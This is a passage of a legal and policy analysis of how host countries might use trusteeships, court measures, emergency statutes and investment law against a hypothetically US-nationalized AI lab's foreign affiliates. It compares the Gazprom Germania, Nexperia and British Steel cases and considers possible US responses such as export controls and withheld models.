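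### The Gulf: contracts and state partners

The United Arab Emirates has no published general screening law comparable to the UK's. Since 2021 foreigners have been able to own most Emirati companies outright, but a cabinet list sets special limits on activities such as defence, banking and telecoms. The list does not include AI separately. Saudi Arabia's current investment law, in force since 2025, requires foreign investors to register and restricts some activities. Its competition authority can also review mergers abroad that affect the Saudi market. Neither country's published law clearly covers a government taking control of an American parent company, though officials in both countries have wide discretion over licences.

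The hypothetical lab only rents computing in the Gulf, so its supplier matters more than these rules, and that supplier is likely to have close ties to the state. The UAE's national security adviser chairs G42, OpenAI's partner in Abu Dhabi. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, the country's main AI company.

A Gulf government that disliked a US takeover might therefore act through the supplier without using a screening law. The supplier could decline to expand the site, insist on new security terms at renewal, or use any termination right in the contract. Even if the supplier had no right to terminate, its government might control the permits and electricity the lab would need to expand the data centre.

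## What other powers have host governments used to take control of a foreign-owned company?

Several European governments have used laws other than investment screening to take control of a foreign-owned company within days, whereas a full UK screening review can take months. Germany took control of the German arm of the Russian gas company Gazprom in 2022, and in 2025 the Netherlands did the same with the chipmaker Nexperia and the UK with British Steel. In all three cases, the foreign owner lost control of the management but kept its shares, at least at first.

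These powers depend on a danger or a management failure rather than a change of ownership, so a host state could also use some of them against an operating order. They would probably work reasonably well on a data centre, but would be much weaker against an AI research company because its staff can leave and its American parent can cut off remote access.

### Gazprom Germania

Gazprom Germania, a Berlin company, owned gas traders and the operator of Germany's largest gas storage site. In late March 2022, a month after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Gazprom gave up the company in a deal that put two little-known Russian firms above it in the ownership chain. The new owner then ordered Gazprom Germania to liquidate itself.

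Gazprom Germania ran critical infrastructure, so a buyer from outside the EU needed approval first, and this buyer had not obtained it. Until it did, the purchase had no effect under German law and the buyer could not exercise its voting rights. The economics ministry therefore treated the buyer's order to liquidate the company as unlawful.

On 4 April the ministry put Gazprom Germania under trusteeship, in which a host government gives its own appointee control of a company's voting rights or management. The appointee was the Federal Network Agency, Germany's energy regulator, which received all the shareholders' votes and could dismiss, appoint and instruct managers. The ministry acted under section 6 of the Foreign Trade and Payments Act, which lets it issue individual orders against dangers to public security, among other things. Such an order normally lapses after six months, so this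 one ran until 30 September.

Germany's trusteeship over Gazprom Germania is the nearest precedent for a host state undoing a change of control higher up a local company's ownership chain. Germany only had to decide who could vote the shares of a German company, which German law governed, so it did not need to reverse anything in Russia. The trustee also gained control of Gazprom Germania's gas-trading business in London, because whoever voted the Berlin company's shares controlled its subsidiaries.

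Gazprom's buyers had ignored a clear duty to seek approval, but it is doubtful that this duty would apply to an act of Congress nationalizing an AI lab. The ministry could still rely on section 6, but it would have to show that the United States posed a danger.

Russia retaliated on 11 May by forbidding Russian companies to deal with most of the group. Gazprom stopped its deliveries, and Gazprom Germania had to buy replacement gas at much higher prices. Germany amended its Energy Security Act to allow trusteeships over critical energy companies that could be renewed, and moved Gazprom Germania's trusteeship to that law in June. By November the state bank KfW had agreed to lend the company up to €13.8 billion. The ministry then cancelled the old shares and made the federal government the sole owner of the company, which had been renamed SEFE. Germany's constitution requires compensation for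 expropriation, but shares in a company that could not survive without state loans were probably worth little.

No German court appears to have ruled on the orders against Gazprom Germania, but in March 2023 the Federal Administrative Court upheld a trusteeship under the same Energy Security Act over the German business of the Russian oil company Rosneft. The court accepted that the ministry could act without first hearing from the owners, because they might have used the time to withdraw money. A lab's parent might therefore learn of a trusteeship only when it took effect.

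### Nexperia

Nexperia, which is based in the Netherlands, makes simple chips that carmakers use in huge numbers. The UK had earlier forced it to sell Newport Wafer Fab. Nexperia belongs to Wingtech, a Chinese company whose founder, Zhang Xuezheng, was also Nexperia's chief executive.

On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, issued an order under the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law meant to keep essential goods available in an emergency. He feared that Zhang was moving Nexperia's technology and production out of Europe. The order barred Nexperia for one year from moving assets, technology or operations, or changing its top managers, without the minister's permission. It did not transfer any shares or replace anyone.

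The next day, Nexperia's own executives asked the Enterprise Chamber, a division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles company disputes, to intervene. The chamber can impose temporary measures when there are well-founded reasons to doubt that a company is being run properly. The executives alleged that Zhang had pushed Nexperia to order far more silicon wafers than it needed from another company he owned. The judges suspended Zhang the same day. On 7 October they confirmed the suspension, placed almost all of Nexperia's shares under an independent administrator and appointed a director with a deciding vote.

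China responded on 4 October by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories. The head of Nexperia's Chinese unit told Yicai Global that about 70% of the company's shipments had come from one plant in Dongguan (*Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*, 2026). Carmakers on three continents warned of stoppages, and Honda cut production. In late October the Dutch headquarters stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, which made the shortage worse. After the United States and China agreed to a trade truce, China began allowing exports for civilian use, and Karremans suspended the ministerial order on 19 November.

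The court measures stayed in force, and in February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered a full investigation of Nexperia's management. Over the rest of the year, the European and Chinese halves of the company became more separate. The Chinese operations found other sources of wafers and resumed work at the Dongguan plant. At Wingtech's request, a Dongguan court froze about 2.14 billion yuan (roughly $300 million) of assets, along with Nexperia's stakes in four of its Chinese subsidiaries, according to *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026) in the state-run newspaper Global Times. In October, Nexperia said it had received no substantive response to its requests for financial data about those subsidiaries, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia says requests for China financial data met no substantive response* (2026).

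In early November, Nexperia sued its owner, Wingtech, for $2 billion in an Amsterdam court. The other defendants are Zhang and two of Nexperia's Chinese companies. The central allegation is that the defendants built a competing supply chain in China (Li, 2026, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*). Wingtech rejects the claim and accuses the court-appointed managers of discriminating against Chinese investors (Global Times, 2026, *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit*).

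On 11 November 2026, the Enterprise Chamber added restrictions, including a requirement that Wingtech and related parties withdraw certain claims in the Chinese courts or face penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech says it will appeal and that the ruling has no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). The court-appointed officials planned to ask investors whether they would buy a majority or minority stake in Nexperia. They deny planning to break up the company, but Wingtech says they proposed separating the Chinese operations, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026).

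By December 2026, Wingtech still owned Nexperia, but the Dutch managers ran it. Dutch law gave them firm control of the headquarters but very little control over the company's largest plant, in Dongguan, which did not follow their instructions. A host state that took over a lab's local company would have the reverse problem, because it could not control the American parent that supplied the models.

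### British Steel

The UK had no suitable law when it decided to intervene in British Steel, so Parliament passed one in a day. The Chinese group Jingye had bought the company in 2020 and owned it through a holding company in Hong Kong and another in the UK. In March 2025 Jingye turned down a £500 million government offer, said it was losing £700,000 a day and began consulting staff on closing the last two working blast furnaces in Britain. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the government's intervention in British Steel's Scunthorpe site* (2026) records that officials at first saw "no affordable solution" and believed they had no legal power to intervene. They reconsidered after learning that orders for raw materials had been cancelled and diverted. If the furnaces had cooled, restarting them would have been difficult and expensive.

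Members of Parliament returned from their holidays on Saturday 12 April 2025 to pass the UK Parliament's *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025*. A minister can use it on a steelmaker if two conditions are met:

- Assets that the company uses in England have gone out of use, or might.
- The minister considers it in the public interest to keep them running.

The minister can use the act even if there is no threat to national security, change of ownership or bad management. The minister can tell the company to sign contracts, appoint officers, make payments or stay out of insolvency. If the company disobeys, or might disobey, the minister can do anything the company could do to keep the assets in use, including entering the site by force. The law treats the minister's actions as the company's own. Disobeying without a reasonable excuse is a crime, with up to two years in prison. It is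 also a crime for another company in the group to deliberately try to obstruct compliance.

Officials arrived at the Scunthorpe steelworks the same day. They kept Jingye's representatives off the site and away from the company's accounts, and within two days British Steel had an interim chief executive. By the end of January 2026, ministers had issued 17 instructions. Jingye still owned every share, but said in a statement carried by AAP, an Australian news agency, that it had lost all control and economic benefit.

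The government had spent £377 million to keep British Steel going by the end of January, most of it as loans to the company, and about £484 million in working capital by mid-May, according to a ministerial statement by McDonald (2026). The act lets the government recover money spent under the minister's step-in powers as a debt from British Steel or others in its group. The National Audit Office doubted that British Steel could repay the funding and estimated that spending could pass £1.5 billion in 2028.

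Fifteen months after the emergency act, the UK also took ownership of British Steel. The *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Act 2026* became law on 15 July 2026, and the *British Steel Limited Property Transfer Regulations 2026* took effect the next day. A minister apologized for not showing the regulations to Parliament first, citing "commercial and diplomatic sensitivities", according to Hansard's *British Steel* (2026). He also said that an independent valuer would decide the compensation, which "could be nil".

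Jingye says the government refused reasonable compensation on the grounds that the company had "no value". Jingye had already begun consultations under the investment treaty between Britain and China, as *Chinese owner of British Steel seeks compensation after state takeover* (China Economic Review, 2026) reported in June. In late August it was still demanding payment for all its losses, according to *Chinese steelmaker Jingye warns UK government may deter more international investment* (Arnoldi, 2026). No court appears to have ruled on either the 2025 takeover or the nationalization.

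### What each power requires and who pays

| Power | What the government or court needs | Who owned the company | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| German trusteeship over Gazprom Germania | A danger to public security; from June 2022, a danger to energy supply | The Russian owner, then the German state from November 2022 | The German state, through loans and new capital |
| Dutch ministerial order on Nexperia | A risk that essential goods will be unavailable in an emergency | Wingtech | Nexperia, from its own revenue |
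| Dutch court measures at Nexperia | Well-founded reasons to doubt the management | Wingtech, with an administrator holding almost all the shares | Nexperia, from its own revenue |
| UK directions to British Steel | Steelmaking assets at risk of going out of use, and the public interest | Jingye, then the UK government from July 2026 | The UK government, mostly through loans |

In both cases where a government paid a company's bills, it ended up owning the company. Two cases are not many, but a state that lends billions to a company that cannot repay has little reason to leave the shares with an absent owner. Nexperia could fund itself, and the Dutch state never took its shares.

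A nationalized lab's foreign subsidiaries might not be able to support themselves if the parent stopped paying them. A data centre might find another customer, but a research company would struggle to replace its parent's fees, so if the host government took over its management, it would probably have to fund the company within months.

### Would they work on a data centre?

Like a steelworks, a data centre can't be moved abroad, and whoever controls the building, the electricity and the local staff can keep it running. But the legal tests apply less clearly to a data centre than to a steelworks.

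If the hypothetical joint venture were in Germany, the Energy Security Act would not apply, because a data centre is not an energy company. The ministry could instead try to use section 6 of the Foreign Trade and Payments Act. A trustee would need to control only the lab's half of the votes, since the local partner owns the rest.

In the Netherlands, the Goods Availability Act would be an awkward choice. Servers and chips are goods, but rented computing is a service, so an order might keep the machines in the country without controlling who used them. The Enterprise Chamber looks more promising, because a partner with half the shares can petition it without waiting for a minister. The partner would have to show more than a change of owner. Evidence that the American parent had made the venture sell computing to US agencies below cost, for example, would be much stronger.

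The UK's 2025 steel act applies only to steelmakers, so Parliament would have to pass another law to cover computing. Suppose Washington issued an operating order telling the lab to switch off a British data centre that served hospitals. The UK's screening powers would probably not apply, because nobody would have acquired any shares. A law modelled on the steel act could easily cover this case, since a minister would need only to say that the site was at risk of going out of use and that the public interest required it to continue.

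The minister would then control working computers, but perhaps not a working model, because the lab might keep its decryption keys in the United States. The data centre could still run openly available models or rent its capacity to another lab. That might satisfy a host state that mainly wanted computing capacity, but it would not satisfy one that wanted to keep a particular model.

### Would they work on a research company?

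The case for emergency powers is much weaker for a research company, because little of what makes it valuable is tied to its premises. Its researchers can resign, and English courts cannot order an employee to work. Its code may already be on American servers. The parent can also close accounts and withdraw access to its models within minutes, whereas Jingye could only have let the furnaces run out of raw materials, which would have taken several weeks.

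The steel act makes it an offence for group companies to obstruct a takeover, and Parliament could copy that provision. An American parent that then cut off its British researchers' access to frustrate a minister's instructions would be committing a crime in Britain. Punishing a parent based in the US would be difficult, though, especially if the US government had ordered it to withdraw the access.

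Taking over the management could still protect research, data and any model weights stored in Britain. But ministers could get most of that protection by using the screening act to order the company to keep them there, without having to run or fund the company. An emergency takeover would make more sense if the act did not apply, or if the company's managers were helping to move its work abroad.

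### Registration as a company under foreign control

A milder consequence of a US takeover concerns transparency. Since July 2025 the UK has had a register of people and organizations that act in Britain for foreign governments, called the Foreign Influence Registration Scheme. Schedule 13 of the UK Parliament's *National Security Act 2023* sets out when a foreign power controls a person, which can be a company. Any one of these is enough:

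- It holds more than 25% of the shares, directly or indirectly.
- It holds more than 25% of the votes, directly or indirectly.
- It has the right to appoint or remove an officer, such as a director, directly or indirectly.
- It has the right to direct or control the company's activities, "in whole or in part", or actually does so.

A further condition covers control through a trust or partnership.

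Schedule 13's test is easier to meet than the screening act's. Under the screening act, a right to appoint directors gives a shareholder a "majority stake" in the parent only if it covers most of the board's votes. Under Schedule 13, a shareholder that has the right to appoint or remove even one officer of the parent indirectly holds the parent's shares in the British company. If the US government took 50% of the imaginary lab on the terms of the Sanders bill, it could probably elect directors. The lab could dispute whether that amounts to a right to appoint them, but if it does, the UK company would be under US control for this purpose.

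A passive 5% stake would meet none of the conditions. A far-reaching operating order might meet the last one even if no shares changed hands. Read literally, the words "in part" could also cover narrower orders like the June 2026 export restrictions on Anthropic, though a court might not accept that reading.

Schedule 13's definition of foreign control matters for the scheme's stricter part, the enhanced tier, which covers almost any activity in the UK directed by a government or organization that ministers have listed. Ministers can list a company only if a foreign power controls it, but meeting the definition does not by itself create a duty to register. Russia and Iran were on this tier when the scheme opened. Adding the United States or a US-controlled lab would require new regulations approved by Parliament, and doing so to an ally would be a serious diplomatic step.

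The scheme's other part, the political influence tier, applies to every foreign government except Ireland's. Anyone a foreign government directs to lobby British ministers, members of Parliament or senior officials must generally register the arrangement within 28 days. The same applies to some public campaigns that hide the foreign government's role. Failing to register is punishable by up to two years in prison.

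For a lab under US control, the duty to register would therefore depend on who gave the instruction. The British company would have nothing to register if it lobbied against a data-centre tax on its own initiative, but it would probably have to register if the US Commerce Department told it to lobby. An instruction from the Delaware parent is less clear. A state-owned company is not automatically a foreign government, so its ordinary commercial lobbying should fall outside the scheme, but the parent might be passing on a request from the US government. That uncertainty would largely disappear if Congress turned the lab into a federal agency. The scheme counts a foreign government's agencies as part of the foreign power, so the British company would have to register lobbying that its head office had directed.

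## Would blocking or unwinding break international law, and how could the United States respond?

A host government that used these powers against a nationalized lab would probably not break international law if it had a genuine security reason and paid for anything it took. But acting legally might not protect it much, because the US government would control the technology that made the foreign affiliate valuable and could withhold that technology without showing that the host had done anything wrong.

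### When a state must pay for foreign property

Customary international law, which binds states even without a treaty, allows a state to take foreign-owned property for a public purpose if the state does not discriminate and pays compensation. Governments have long disagreed about how much to pay. The United States has insisted since 1938 on "prompt, adequate and effective" compensation, while a 1962 resolution of the UN General Assembly called for "appropriate" compensation.

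A state usually owes no compensation when an ordinary, good-faith regulation lowers the value of a foreign company. Tribunals distinguish regulation from a taking mainly by how much the owner lost, how long the loss lasted, and why the state acted. An order to keep the British company's research data in the UK would almost certainly count as regulation.

A trusteeship is harder to classify as either regulation or a taking. In *Tippetts v. TAMS-AFFA* (1984), Iran had appointed a manager to run an engineering partnership half-owned by an American firm. The tribunal that handled claims between the two countries held that government control becomes a taking once the owner has lost "fundamental rights of ownership" and the loss is "not merely ephemeral". A six-month trusteeship over the lab's half of the EU joint venture might pass as regulation, but one that the host kept renewing for years probably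 would not.

Blocking an acquisition is easier to justify than unwinding one, because customary international law does not require a state to admit foreign investors. A nationalization blurs that distinction because the lab's American parent would already own the British company. A forced sale would therefore affect an existing investor, even if its purpose was to keep out a new controller.

No international ruling seems to settle whether a forced sale at a depressed price is a taking. In the earlier example, a British company worth £2 billion was sold for £1.4 billion. The UK could compare its order to a competition authority telling a company to sell a division, and point out that the parent had received 70% of the value. The parent would reply that it had lost the whole company and, as LetterOne argued over Upp, that the order had driven down the price. If a tribunal found a taking, the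 parent would have a good claim to the shortfall, because the usual method of calculating compensation ignores any fall in value caused by news of the taking.

A forced sale for a documented security reason, with enough time and several possible buyers, would probably count as regulation. It would look much more like a taking if the host government set a short deadline, excluded most bidders and then bought the company.

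### Italy's requisition of an American factory

The United States made a similar complaint at the International Court of Justice in *Elettronica Sicula S.p.A. (ELSI)* (1989). The American company Raytheon and its subsidiary Machlett owned all of ELSI, which made electronic components in Palermo and had just under 900 workers. ELSI could not cover its debts, and in March 1968 Raytheon decided to close it and sell its assets. ELSI owed about 13.1 billion lire. Its assets had a book value of 18.6 billion, but Raytheon's finance chief expected a quick sale to raise only 10.8 billion.

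On 1 April, three days after ELSI sent dismissal letters, the mayor of Palermo requisitioned the factory for six months. ELSI filed for bankruptcy that month. It had appealed against the requisition, but a senior official did not annul the order until 16 months later. By then, a subsidiary of the Italian state group IRI had bought the factory. Raytheon and Machlett received nothing from the bankruptcy.

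The United States argued that Italy had broken a 1948 treaty that let American companies "control and manage" their Italian subsidiaries. Four of the five judges ruled for Italy. They accepted that a requisition would normally interfere with that right, but found that the United States had not shown that this one caused the loss. They doubted that Raytheon could have carried out its orderly sale even without the requisition, given ELSI's debts, the dismissed workers' claims and the hostility of local officials.

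The judges also rejected the claim that Italy had taken the factory. The requisition was temporary and open to appeal, so it could be a taking only if it caused a "significant deprivation". They suggested it might have caused one if ELSI had stayed solvent while Italy extended the requisition and delayed the appeal. The United States had described how a state company acquired the factory at a low price. The judges said this might amount to a disguised expropriation, but the United States had dropped any allegation that Italian officials conspired to bring it about.

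The judges also found that the requisition was not arbitrary, even though it was unlawful under Italian law. They defined arbitrariness as "a wilful disregard of due process of law". A British minister could therefore lose a case in the High Court without having broken international law.

Judge Schwebel argued in dissent that ELSI's solvency depended on Raytheon, which had ample money and was ready to fund an orderly sale. The same disagreement could arise over an AI lab. If Washington stopped paying the British research company and the UK then took over its management, the UK could argue, as Italy did, that the company was already failing. Washington could answer that the parent would have funded an orderly closure. The UK would have a much weaker defence if it took over a healthy company and kept control for years.

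### What the likely host countries have promised

The United States needed a treaty to take Italy to court, but it has few modern investment treaties with the countries where AI labs operate. *United States of America*, a list from the UN trade and development body UNCTAD, shows 39 American investment treaties in force. None is with the UK, Germany, the Netherlands, France, Ireland, Japan, Norway, Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. International Investment Agreements (IIAs)*, investment treaties and trade agreements together covered only 21% of American direct investment abroad at the end of 2013.

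Older friendship, commerce and navigation treaties partly fill the gap. Morgan Lewis' *U.S. Treaties* (2012) lists them with the UK, Germany, France, Ireland, the Netherlands, Japan and Norway, among others, as of June 2012. There is no sign that any of these countries has since ended its treaty. Verdragenbank's *Treaty of Friendship, Commerce and Navigation*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, shows the Dutch treaty in force since December 1957, with no end date.

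| Host | Main agreement with the United States | Protection for an affiliate | Who can bring a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 1815 commerce convention | General protection for merchants, subject to local law | The US government, through diplomacy |
| Germany | 1954 friendship treaty | Right to control local companies; compensation for takings | The US government, in arbitration |
| Netherlands, Japan | Friendship treaties from the 1950s | Similar to Germany's | The US government, at the International Court of Justice |
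| South Korea, Singapore | Trade agreements with investment chapters | Detailed rules on takings and fair treatment | The investor itself |
| Australia | Trade agreement with an investment chapter | Detailed rules on takings and fair treatment | Generally only the US government |
| United Arab Emirates | None that protects investments | Customary law only | The US government, through diplomacy |

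The UK has promised the least of any European host. Its 1815 convention with the United States applies only to British territory in Europe, according to *Treaty Countries*, an archived State Department visa list. The convention has no rule on compensation. The United States could also rely on the UK's commitments under the World Trade Organization's services agreement. But it has blocked new judges for the WTO's appeal body, which stopped working in 2019, so the UK could stall an adverse ruling by appealing it.

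Germany promised much more in the *Germany Friendship, Commerce, and Navigation Treaty* (1954). The treaty lets American companies acquire majority interests in German companies and manage them. Germany may take their property only for the public benefit and must pay "the equivalent of the property taken". It must arrange how to set and pay that compensation by the time it takes the property. Either country can end the treaty with a year's notice.

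The legal protection for a lab's assets in the EU would depend partly on which country they were in. Nine of the American investment treaties in force are with EU members in central and eastern Europe, including Poland, Czechia and Romania. These treaties let investors bring their own arbitration claims, so a lab's data centre in Poland would have better protection than the same data centre in Germany.

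### How the security exceptions work

A host would probably cite national security in its defence, and who judges that defence would depend on the treaty's wording. The German treaty permits measures "necessary to protect its essential security interests". In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice treated a defence under similar wording as open to judicial review, and found that an American trade embargo and other measures had not been necessary. Germany would therefore need evidence that a milder measure, such as ring-fencing the data, would not have been enough.

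Newer agreements usually let a government take whatever measures it "considers necessary" for its security. A footnote in the US trade agreement with South Korea goes further and requires an arbitration tribunal to find that this exception applies whenever a government invokes it. A US investor in South Korea can bring its own claim, but South Korea can defeat it by invoking the exception. A US investor in Germany has to persuade the US government to bring the claim, but arbitrators can examine Germany's reasons.

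The US government might hesitate to argue for a narrow reading of these exceptions, because it relies on broad security powers to screen foreign investment and other countries could use its arguments against it.

### Who could claim once the lab is state-owned

A government-owned company can still be an investor. The leading case concerns CSOB, a bank mostly owned by the Czech state. UNCTAD's *CSOB v. Slovakia* describes a dispute over an agreement to restructure the bank's finances before its planned privatization. Slovakia objected that the World Bank's arbitration centre (ICSID) hears claims by private investors, not by states. In ICSID's *Decision of the Tribunal on Objections to Jurisdiction* (1999), the arbitrators asked whether CSOB was acting as the government's agent or performing an essentially governmental function. They looked at what the bank did rather than why, and found that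 its banking was commercial even when it served state policy, so the claim could proceed.

Another tribunal used this test in *Beijing Urban Construction v. Yemen* (2017). A Chinese state-owned builder was working on an airport terminal in Yemen, and the arbitrators let its claim proceed because it had acted as an ordinary contractor.

A nationalized lab that sold subscriptions and rented computing would probably pass too, even if its board pursued public safety, as the Sanders bill would require. It might fail if the affiliate mainly processed American intelligence. The trade agreements with South Korea and Singapore largely avoid the problem because they expressly cover state enterprises.

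Under the German treaty, any company formed under American law counts as an American company, whether or not it is privately owned. The treaty also allows for state-owned businesses operating in the other country, since it denies them immunity from lawsuits and taxes there. However, the lab might lose one protection if it were nationalized. When Germany brings "privately owned enterprises" under public ownership or control, it must treat businesses with substantial American ownership no worse than German ones. Germany could argue that a subsidiary of the US government is not privately owned.

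The lab's former shareholders would have little claim against the host country. They would no longer own the parent after the takeover, so the new owner would bear the loss from a later forced sale in Britain. Even while they held shares, they would have faced the general rule from the *Barcelona Traction* case (1970) that harm to a company is not a legal wrong to its shareholders. They would normally seek compensation from the US government for the takeover under the Fifth Amendment. Foreign shareholders might also have a treaty claim against the United States, as a Singaporean fund could under the US–Singapore trade agreement.

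The timing of the host country's action could affect how much all the former shareholders receive. If the UK froze the British subsidiary before Congress took the parent, the US government could argue that the lab was already worth less on the day of the taking. The former shareholders would reply that the UK had acted only because of the coming nationalization, so the US government should bear that loss.

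### Withholding models and chips

The United States could respond without first winning a legal case. One option is retorsion, an unfriendly act that breaks no legal obligation, such as ending voluntary aid. Withholding software updates from a company that a host country has seized would usually qualify, unless a contract required the updates. China's export ban after the Dutch order on Nexperia showed how quickly an owner's home country can retaliate.

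If Washington owned the lab, its simplest response would be to have the parent company bar the affiliate from using its models and withhold new ones. While a lab is private, the government has to rely on export controls to do this, and their reach is less certain. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that the June 2026 directive to Anthropic required a licence to export the two models to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Read literally, such an order would cut off most of the staff at a lab's own British research company.

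The US government has no general licensing rule for model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Commerce Department rule in force since 19 November, repealed the Biden-era system that would have created one. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) notes that the rule also removed the export category for weights. Commerce could still send a lab an individual directive, as it did in June. Vagle's *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026) says it is unclear whether model weights count as speech, so a private lab might challenge a directive on free-speech grounds, though a government-owned lab would be unlikely to sue.

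Chips face more detailed controls. The November rule requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. Companies with an American ultimate parent are exempt if the required reports are filed. If Singapore forced the lab to sell its local data-centre company to a Singaporean buyer, that company would lose the exemption for new chips. Selling the installed chips separately would probably need a licence too.

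The UK and Germany are not on that list, but the Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. A host could not easily avoid American controls by buying chips elsewhere, because the controls also cover many foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. Morrison Foerster confirms that this part of the rules still applies worldwide.

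Washington could also limit whom the seized data centre served. The November rule requires a licence before a data centre anywhere supplies large amounts of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", roughly the combined rating of 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Morrison Foerster says the rule also covers later changes in use, even by someone who had no part in the original sale. A buyer that had lost the American lab as a tenant would therefore need a licence to replace it with a large Chinese one.

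The Bureau of Industry and Security has also threatened to impose import restrictions, new chip licence requirements and a lower status under US export controls on countries that tolerate evasion of the rule. A forced sale would not by itself be evasion, but the threat shows which penalties the department would consider using against governments.

### Tariffs and security cooperation

The United States could not lawfully impose tariffs as quickly as it did in 2025. The Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the emergency-powers law behind many of President Trump's tariffs does not authorize tariffs. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 would suit this dispute better, since it lets the US government respond to foreign practices that unfairly burden American commerce, but it requires an investigation and consultations first. Tariffs above the limits agreed at the WTO would also need a legal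 justification, unlike a refusal to send updates.

Even the threat of US tariffs might influence a government's decision. In January 2026 Trump announced tariffs on eight European countries, including the UK and Germany, because they opposed his plan to acquire Greenland, but he dropped the tariffs within days. If he threatened tariffs to make Germany abandon a review of an AI lab, the EU could respond by restricting trade, services and investment under its 2023 law against economic coercion. That would need the support of a large majority of EU governments.

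Security cooperation is the most powerful source of US leverage, but also the least suitable. The UK depends on the United States for intelligence and for the missiles that carry its nuclear weapons. Such pressure is possible, since Washington briefly stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine in March 2025 to put pressure on its government. But the United States also uses British and German bases, and putting those arrangements at risk over a research company would be an extreme step.

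### What an unwound affiliate would be worth

These threats matter because much of what a host country could seize depends on the parent company. The table covers the British research company and a data centre, on the assumption that the host country lawfully controls each.

| What the host would hold | Use without the parent | How Washington could reduce its value |
|---|---|---|
| Building and power supply | Fully usable | Hardly at all |
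| Installed chips | Usable for several years | Refuse replacements and limit who may use them |
| Research staff | Useful while they stay and someone pays them | Offer them jobs at the parent |
| Local research and data | Usable if the company owns them | Withhold the models they were made for |
| Readable copy of a model | Usable with enough chips and the right software | Send no updates and dispute the right to use it |
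| Encrypted copy of a model | Useless | Keep the keys |

Restricting chips would work more slowly than cutting off the parent's own models, which would take effect the same day. Suppose the joint venture spent €500 million on its building and power supply and €1.5 billion on chips that last five years. If it could not replace the chips, they would lose €300 million in book value each year. After two years the site would still have a book value of €1.4 billion, ignoring wear on the building, and in the meantime it could run openly available models or serve another lab.

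A readable copy of the model would be the most valuable thing the host country could obtain, because it could keep a government service or a hospital system running on it. The copy would soon fall behind newer models, though, and the host would have to find and fix its security flaws without the people who built it. The copy would also be the hardest thing to keep lawfully. If the host passed a law letting the affiliate go on using the weights without paying, the United States could call that a taking of the parent's technology. This claim would be stronger than one over a forced sale, because a sale would bring the parent some money.

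### Would host countries defer to an ally?

Allied governments have good reasons to leave a nationalized lab alone. They would want to keep access to its models, and many already trust the US government with far more sensitive things than a research company's data. Some officials might welcome the change, since a government owner could better protect model weights from Chinese or Russian spies. Mexico tolerated the US government's stake in Citigroup, although it expected the stake to be temporary.

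State ownership would also remove one protection for the host country. A private lab wants foreign customers, and it can challenge an American order in court or at least complain publicly. A board elected by the US government would have little reason to do either. The government could also accept commercial losses that private shareholders would not, which would make a threat to cut off British users more credible. The June directive already treated British and German users like those of any other foreign country.

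Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different measures. The case for deference is strongest when the host is considering a forced sale, which would anger the US government and leave the host with a company that had lost its models. The case is much weaker for an order to keep British data and code in the UK under British control, because that would do little harm to US interests and would protect the UK from the risk that state ownership adds. Allied hosts would therefore be more likely to impose conditions than to force a sale. They might go further if the US government had already used the lab against them, since they would have less cooperation left to lose.
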